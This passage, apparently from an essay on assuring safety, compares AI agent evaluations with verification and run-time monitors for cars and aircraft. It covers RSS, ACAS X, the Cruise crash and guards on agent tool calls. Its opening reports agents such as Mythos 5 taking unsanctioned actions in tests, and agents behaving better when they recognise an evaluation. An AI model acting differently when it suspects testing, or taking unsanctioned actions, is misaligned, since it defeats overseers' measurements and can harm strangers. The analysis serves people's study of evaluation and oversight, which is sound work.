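The scenarios cover one kind of misconduct in one kind of task, and they begin after the permitted route has failed. The 60% figure therefore does not estimate how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that it does.

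This test can be roughly compared with events on the real internet. In July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The two models rank in the same order in the simulation, at 60% and 7%, which is mildly reassuring about the simulator. But the July figures include less serious actions, and those runs were also tests, so neither set of figures comes from ordinary use.

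Some models also noticed that the environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore be too high, because a model might do things in an apparent simulation that it would not do to real people. Mythos 5 was less consistent. In one excerpt it concluded from a website's certificate that it had reached the real GitHub, and in another it concluded that everything, including the certificate, was simulated.

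### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that believes its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the measured failure rate too low. Researchers call this belief "evaluation awareness", even when it is mistaken or the agent doesn't mention it. A self-driving car normally doesn't brake earlier for a simulated pedestrian than for a real one, so engineers can usually leave this problem out of their statistics.

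In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised this possibility far more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

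The problem has since grown. In one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose an agent always behaves well when it suspects a test, but misbehaves a quarter of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks, testers would measure a failure rate of 0.04 × 0.25 = 1%, while its failure rate in use would be 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

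Testers could instead count only the runs in which the agent expressed no suspicion, which leaves 40 out of 1,000. By the 3/p rule, 40 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7.5%. Those runs may also come from unusual scenarios, and the agent may have recognised some of them as tests without saying so.

These numbers are a worst case, because an agent can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a closer measure of the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". Mythos 5.2 met a threshold for this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the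 choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Running the same scenario with and without a clue that it is a test shows directly whether the clue changes an agent's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for Claude Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, on a task with an obvious but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the older Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it).

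Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated in most of peralice's purpose-built traps, but it did cheat in an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to be flawed. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an effect this large, even in one task, is a good reason to make such paired runs routine. They can't be used to measure how often an agent cheats in real use, because it may suspect a test even without the added line.

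According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found high levels of evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. As a result, Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that turned on full emissions controls only during official tests. In these tests, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software detected a test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen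 oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, without disclosing what they would be. The European Union had been preparing on-road tests before the scandal and made them compulsory for new car models from September 2017. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

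Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code that made cars behave differently during emissions tests, so investigators could look for it and prosecutors could hold people responsible. During training, a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and an inspector has no single line of code to find. Punishing the developer for deliberate cheating would not address this.

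Changing the tests is more promising. Undisclosed scenarios, like the EPA's undisclosed driving conditions, stop a developer from tuning a model to known cases, although the model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as artificial. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses a related problem by requiring evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming (Apollo Research, 2026). It also requires safety margins that allow for the limits of the assessment.

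On-road testing is harder to copy for AI agents. A diesel car that fails its road test only emits some extra fumes, but an agent that fails on the open internet may do to a stranger what Mythos 5 tried to do in July. Developers can instead compare test results with records of the agent's ordinary work, where real users supply the tasks. This adds no risk to normal service, but developers learn of a failure only after it has happened, and only if a reviewer notices it.

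## Proofs about cars and aircraft under stated assumptions

Unlike a test, a proof covers every run that the environment model allows. Engineers have produced such proofs for cars in traffic and for aircraft on collision courses, each under a short list of assumptions.

### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It was written at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, with the aim that the car should never cause a crash. No rules can keep a car out of every crash, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

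When one car follows another in the same direction, it has to keep at least this distance:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Here are the symbols, with values for an example at 72 km/h:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| u | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the following car | 1 s |
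| a | The most the following car accelerates during its response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | The least it brakes after that | 4 m/s² |
| B | The hardest the car ahead brakes | 8 m/s² |

In the formula's worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it ever will, while the follower speeds up for its whole response time and then brakes as gently as the rules allow. In the example, the follower covers 21.5 m in the first second and reaches 23 m/s, then needs another 66.1 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 m. The follower therefore needs a gap of 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 m.

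The proof covers a drive of any length. If the gap shrinks below d, the follower has ρ seconds before it must brake at b or harder, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap was safe just before it fell below d, so by the definition of d the follower has enough room to do this without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small.

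RSS has a similar formula for sideways movement, and two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. A car can work out its limits for each nearby car separately and obey the strictest, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that these limits never conflict. They also prove that if every car obeys the rules, no cars collide.

### When the car ahead stops dead

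The formula assumes that the car ahead travels 25 m while braking. If that car hits a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, and the follower needs the full 87.6 m to stop. With a gap of 62.6 m, a follower that did the minimum the rules require would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. A follower that held its speed for the first second and then braked at 8 m/s² would stop with nearly 18 m to spare, but the rules do not guarantee this response.

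Keeping 87.6 m at all times would cover this case. It amounts to setting B to infinity, so the follower treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. If all cars are 5 m long and travel at 20 m/s, the larger gap cuts a lane's capacity from about 1,070 cars an hour to about 780. They want regulators to choose the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

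The proof for following another car assumes that:

- the car ahead never brakes harder than B and never reverses;
- the follower responds within ρ, accelerates by no more than a until then, and can brake at b on the road surface beneath it;
- the follower knows both speeds and the gap;
- the gap is safe at the start.

The stronger result, that nobody collides, also requires everyone else to obey the rules.

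Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors separately. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving and hope to support that figure with only about 100,000 hours of recorded data, by having independent sensor systems detect each object. The arithmetic works if the systems fail independently. Two systems that each failed once in 32,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and by the 3/p rule it takes about 95,000 hours of data to show that one of them is that reliable. But fog could blind both systems at once, so their failures may not be independent.

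Even with perfect sensors, RSS guarantees only that a car following its rules will not be responsible for a crash, so the car can still kill someone. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light and then steps out closer than the safe distance. Under RSS, a car with a green light may pass at normal speed and is not responsible if it hits the pedestrian. RSS does require a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

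### IEEE 2846

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a minimum list of "reasonably foreseeable" assumptions that a car's safety model must make about how other road users move.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only motion and relies on regulators or manufacturers to refine its list of assumptions. For example, the standard does not explain how the assumptions should change with the operational design domain. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), it also has no procedure for checking whether a car conforms, does not prescribe how the car should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe around each other.

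The assumptions also need numerical values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) uses recorded driving to derive limits for four traffic scenarios and to show how often such behaviour occurs. The frequencies at least make the remaining risk visible. For example, a braking limit that covered 99.9% of recorded cases would leave one in 1,000 outside the proof.

### Objections to RSS

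*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that varying and uncertain road conditions make it hard to guarantee a car's safety without making it drive too cautiously. It also warns that a change in the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the rules. Suppose the follower in the example drives onto a wet patch where it can brake at only 3 m/s², while the car ahead has already reached dry road. The safe distance rises from 62.6 m to 84.7 m, so a follower that was keeping the earlier safe distance is now 22 m too close.

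Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different values on different surfaces. This helps only if the car knows which surface it is about to reach, and the 2019 paper treats that as uncertain. I think this is the most serious objection, because improving the proof cannot help the car determine how slippery the road is.

Another objection is that people break rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) considers it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow RSS exactly, though it still uses the rules to assign responsibility for simulated crashes. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) accepts that the full guarantee holds only when everyone complies. It proposes building RSS into driver-assistance systems, so that cars with human drivers would brake early enough to comply.

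Critics also found gaps in the mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the rules were not in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences systematically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) filled part of this gap by formalising the rules for following another car and proving them collision-free in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining decisions with continuous motion. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) showed that delays may lead two cars to calculate different times at which a situation became dangerous, and restated the theorem about responsibility to allow for this.

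### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X, the collision avoidance system for aircraft, tells pilots to change or keep their vertical speed, for example "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its designers calculated the advice beforehand using a Markov decision process, which is a model of repeated decisions with partly random results. It has four parts:

- **States**: the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and the previous advice.
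- **Actions**: the available advice, including none.
- **Probabilities**: how likely each next state is, given the present state and the advice. They reflect how the aircraft may move.
- **Costs**: a large cost for a near mid-air collision and a small one for issuing advice, because pilots will not accept a system that interrupts them constantly.

Let Q(s, x) be the expected total cost of giving advice x in state s and choosing the best advice from then on. Then:

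Q(s, x) = cost(s, x) + Σ P(s′ | s, x) × min Q(s′, x′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the next advice x′. A computer solves this equation for every state and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advice with the best score.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 10 points for giving advice. If advice would reduce the chance of a near collision from 0.05% to 0.01%, it would raise the expected penalty from 5 points to 11, so the system doesn't give it. If advice would reduce the chance from 1% to 0.1%, the expected penalty would fall from 100 points to 20, so the system gives the advice.

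The table is therefore designed to allow some risk. It is also optimal only for the probabilities and penalties used to compute it, so engineers need separate evidence that its advice avoids collisions. Simulations with aircraft encounter models provide some, but they cover a finite number of encounters.

### Proving which advice is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked the table against an independent model without probabilities. The table was too large for a direct proof, so they worked out a safe region for each kind of advice, meaning the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot have a near collision. They then compared these regions with the advice in the table.

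As a simplified example, suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, and one pilot receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft then takes another 5.6 seconds to gain the 100 feet of height it needs. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft are at least 10.6 seconds away from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A pilot who climbs faster gains height sooner, so checking the slowest permitted climb covers all the others.

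Jeannin and colleagues wrote two formulas for each safe region. According to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the first refers to every future moment, so its meaning is clear and the proof is simpler, but it is slow to check. The second divides the region into cases that a computer can check quickly. The researchers proved that the two are equivalent, and used KeYmaera X to verify that advice within the region prevents near collisions for unlimited time. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that this took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that derives the second formula automatically.

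The proof assumes that:

- there are only two aircraft, and neither changes its horizontal speed or direction;
- the other aircraft keeps the same vertical speed;
- the pilot starts to follow the advice within a stated delay, typically 5 seconds for initial advice and 3 seconds for stronger advice;
- the pilot then accelerates at no less than a stated rate, and never beyond a stated maximum.

Pilots have not always followed such advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after air traffic control gave instructions that conflicted with those from TCAS, the older system.

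### Where the advice was unsafe

Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648 billion states for which the table stores scores, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and did not check values interpolated between the stored states. This part of their work is therefore a very thorough test, as they acknowledge, and the proof covers only the safe regions.

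The researchers first checked the roughly 196 billion states with no earlier advice in force. In about 15 billion of them, the table's advice was outside its safe region even though other advice would have been inside. Many of these cases were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. They therefore proved a looser condition, which accepts advice as long as later advice can still prevent a near collision. Between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion states failed this check, depending on how quickly and how sharply the pilot was assumed to react. In a further 11 to 14 billion, no available advice met the condition.

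These counts do not measure how often ACAS X would fail in flight, because some states are far more common than others. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a state that fails them is not always dangerous.

Some of the failures were real problems, however. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 600 feet higher, descends at 1,500. If both continue, the other aircraft will be about 560 feet below when their paths cross in 20 seconds. But the table's advice is "do not climb", and a pilot who levels off at once ends up about 30 feet below the other aircraft. Unless the system corrects its advice in time, it will cause a near collision. The ACAS X developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and were already changing it.

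In the other detailed example, later advice cannot prevent a near collision. An aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and a second aircraft 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's advice to the first aircraft is to maintain its descent. The system can later request a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, so the second aircraft still catches up. Advice to climb would have avoided the near collision.

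These results were for version 13 of a table still under development. The researchers passed their examples to the developers, who could use them as test cases. The proof gave the engineers an independent standard for finding bad advice, though it did not show that the whole system was safe.

### Proofs about a single network

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes up more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height.

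*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving properties of these networks. Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A naive proof would have to consider all 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of units that are on or off. Reluplex treats the rest of the network as linear equations. It lets some units temporarily have inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and considers the on and off cases separately only when the repairs keep failing. It either finds an input that violates the property or shows that there is none.

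| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option | False for 35 of 36 networks |
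| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises only that or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

The researchers later accepted the 35 violations, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. In the last row, the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Some proofs were slow, and proving one property of a single network took 50 hours.

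### From one network to the whole loop

A proof about one network covers only a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a sequence of advice and movements. A set of networks could advise left and right turns in alternate seconds and satisfy the first row of the table every time, while the aircraft flew almost straight into the danger ahead. To rule this out, the proof must include how the aircraft moves and which advice comes next.

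Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They assumed the easiest conditions for the networks: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice exactly and at once, and a second aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed.

The researchers started from every possible near collision and worked backward one second at a time, looking for earlier states from which the networks' advice would have led there. If this chain reached a state in which the aircraft were still beyond the system's range of about 60,760 feet, a collision was possible even when the system could give advice from the moment the aircraft came within range. To keep the number of cases finite, the researchers rounded positions, speeds and angles before giving them to the networks, which left 1,267,200 groups of near collisions to trace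 back.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these cases without rounding, the original networks also caused collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the networks turned it back into danger.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the speed of the aircraft carrying the system. They proved the rounded version safe for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second in about 32 minutes. The original range started at 100 feet per second, and the restricted range is roughly 590 to 710 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises. The restriction that made the proof possible therefore excludes almost every aircraft that would use the system. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision when using the original networks.

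For comparison, 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations each were run under the same assumptions. When the aircraft were at the same height throughout, each batch produced about 17 collisions. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches produced none. A developer who relied on one such batch would probably have concluded there was no problem.

The result applies to an early prototype. It is consistent with the proofs in *Reluplex*, because each network can satisfy the properties proved for it even when the loop leads to a collision.

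### How far these proofs had scaled by 2026

A proof about the loop can supply the property to prove about the network, which connects the two kinds of proof. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start with a control envelope, a set of actions already proved safe in every state the proof covers. They then check that the network always chooses an action within the envelope. If it does, the loop is safe for unlimited time, whereas most tools that analyse the whole loop cover only a fixed period, often seconds.

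They applied this to networks that imitate the vertical version of ACAS X, using the safe regions from Jeannin and colleagues as the envelope. The check assumed that the other aircraft flew level, and it left out "clear of conflict" advice. Of the eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, the networks were safe in two and unsafe in six. In one unsafe case, the advice switched from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, they found unsafe advice even in the two cases that had passed.

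The largest network they verified had 270 ReLUs, which they considered close to the limit for verifying properties that must hold for all inputs. Other tools could handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but could only show that small changes to one particular input do not alter the output. The language model inside an AI agent is far larger than any of these networks.

Tools have become faster since 2017, yet the ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test for them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes 186 problems about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each, though some originally took days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes network verification as an open problem. The 2026 competition tightened its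 rules on rounding errors. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small margin, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample to it.

A verification tool may itself contain mistakes, so some tools produce a proof that a separate program can check, but this takes more work. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests one such tool on six sets of problems, including ACAS Xu and every other competition benchmark that the tool could reasonably handle. Standard problems for verifying the whole control loop are also small. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) lists balancing a pendulum, flying a quadcopter and docking a spacecraft, each with fixed equations of motion.

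Engineers can also avoid relying on the network's accuracy. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) pairs a compressed ACAS X network with a small table that corrects every case where the network disagrees with the original table. The combination matches the original table exactly, including any unsafe advice, such as the kind Jeannin and colleagues found. A control envelope offers more protection because it comes from a proof about the aircraft's motion. The envelope also doesn't depend on the controller's size, so a monitor can enforce it on a network too large to verify.

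## Run-time monitors and fallback

A monitor that keeps an unverified controller inside a proved envelope is an example of run-time assurance. The main controller, which might be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action. A simpler, verified monitor predicts where that action would lead, and a backup controller takes over if the action would leave no safe way out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) says that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the monitor again.

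### When the backup takes over

The monitor has to check whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. Checking only that nothing has gone wrong yet is not enough. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose the system is in state x and the controller proposes action u. Engineers define a set A of allowed states, such as not touching the wall. Within A, they define a smaller set B, where the backup can keep the system for as long as necessary, such as standing still. The monitor calculates s₀, the state one time step after taking action u. It then simulates the backup from there, which gives the states s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The switching rule is:

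use u if s₀, s₁, …, s_N are all in A and s_N is in B; otherwise use the backup

If the system starts in a state from which the backup can reach B safely, it always stays in such a state. The monitor accepts an action only after checking that a safe route to B exists from the next state. If it rejects the action, the backup takes the first step along the safe route that already exists from the current state.

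Suppose a robot cart travels towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. Its controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 s. The cart would cover 1.0 m in that time and then need 10.4 m to stop from its new speed, a total of 11.4 m. If the wall is 12 m away, the monitor allows this. If it is 11 m away, the backup brakes at once and the cart stops with 1 m to spare.

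But if the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop. If the backup starts braking 11 m from the wall, the cart hits it at about 3.5 m/s. Engineers can set the monitor to assume the weaker braking, so that it rejects the same acceleration at any distance below 14.0 m. On a dry floor, the monitor would then intervene 2.6 m earlier than necessary. A larger buffer protects against more errors in the model but causes more false alarms.

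The acceptable balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than opening for nobody. Some designs also soften the intervention by calculating the safe action closest to the one proposed, so the cart might accelerate less instead of braking fully.

### Simplex and ASTM F3269

The Simplex architecture switches between two complete controllers. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft runs a complex controller alongside a second one, which is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

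With Simplex, the monitor and the backup have to be proven correct instead of the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that both must run correctly in every control cycle, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three run on one computer, a crash of that computer stops the backup too.

The standards organisation ASTM published F3269 as its first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe its architecture, which allows several backups, such as one to avoid other aircraft, one to avoid the ground and one to stay out of no-fly zones. When these conflict, one existing design deals with the most critical danger first, so it might climb away from a hill into a no-fly zone. A combined backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build. A second version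 of the standard also allows designs that adjust the proposed action instead of switching controllers.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

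Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, plus a buffer. It starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path would meet the terrain. Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off.

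That order mattered because pilots would not have tolerated false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. That leaves little room for error, since an aircraft falling as fast as the student's loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

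The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The count of saves is stronger evidence than that percentage, because each save happened on a particular flight and the system records data whenever it acts.

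Auto GCAS has an unusually convenient environment, with advantages that a car lacks. The ground does not move or react, surveyors can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### Leaving the operational design domain

A car uses a similar arrangement when it leaves its operational design domain. It can detect some departures directly by comparing its position with a map, the time with its permitted hours, or the distance its sensors can see with a minimum. It has to infer others from signs such as conflicting sensor readings or a tracked object that suddenly vanishes. It then needs a fallback, such as slowing down, pulling over, stopping in its lane or calling a remote operator.

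The monitor also has to act while the fallback still works. The imaginary robotaxi described earlier needs 39 m to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, so in thickening fog it has to slow down before visibility drops below 39 m.

The fallback should end in a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the name overstates the requirement. The engineering document that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky one. In a model that contains only the car, standing still belongs in set B because nothing more can happen. On a real street, where the car stops and how it gets there affect other people.

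### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what followed from reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are relative to the Cruise car's impact:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
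| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, and drags her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The car was carrying out its fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between staying put and pulling over, partly based on where the impact occurred. It misclassified this one as a side impact and pulled over. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never recognized them as a person's. The car stopped early only because it was not moving as it should, and otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

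Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them move away quickly.

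The switching rule does not protect against this kind of error. If the monitor's estimate of the state misses a pedestrian, pulling over appears safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception itself, so that the learned and safety-critical parts of a system can interpret the scene together.

Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, a company would have to drive 30 to 300 million miles without such a collision to rule out a fault that rare, so engineers have to test the fallback in staged scenarios. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was in the same situation.

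### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, cars caused trouble by staying put. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote operator to confirm that it was safe to go. A surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. A resident quoted by Fortune (2025) counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home.

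Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every four hours, and each answer takes a minute. Five operators can handle the resulting 250 requests an hour. If every car starts asking six times an hour, there are 6,000 requests an hour, and even 50 operators could answer only half of them. Asking for help is a sensible fallback for one car, but the whole fleet shares the same operators, and a power cut makes all the cars need them at once.

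The cars also share their connection to the operators. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too, and warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire. Some of the stopped cars blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that when this happens operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

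Waymo paused its service and brought the cars back in waves. It now gives them information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the demand for operators but relies more on the car's own judgement. Cruise made the opposite change because its car had acted too soon.

### Guards on an agent's tool calls

An AI agent can use the same architecture. The language model proposes a tool call, a guard checks it, and the fallback is to block the call, ask the user or stop. Prediction is the difficult part, because the laws of motion that the cart's monitor can rely on have no equivalent for what happens after an agent sends an email. Guards therefore tend to check a call against rules without working out all its consequences. *POLAR* (2026), for example, compares a planned sequence of calls with what is known about the current state, but does not simulate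 the complete state that would follow.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might run before any bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a verified family member, and ask the user to confirm if not. Rules can also stop the task, run a preset action or have the model reconsider.

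Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a programming agent 750 requests for risky code, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 were not flagged and did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules missed 31 of 364 programs, or about 9%. Of the 333 flagged programs, the researchers judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The rules also stopped every hazardous task given to a household-robot agent, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules, a driving agent obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it.

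These are good results with modest overhead, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

AgentSpec models only the parts of the environment that its conditions mention. The rule against pouring water on a laptop, for instance, uses a list of objects that are allowed to get wet. If someone leaves a phone among the leaves of a houseplant, the rule still allows the agent to water the plant.

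**Agent-C.** Some harms depend on the sequence of several tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and translates the updated record into a logical formula. A solver checks whether the formula is consistent with the rules. If it isn't, the language model has to generate a different call.

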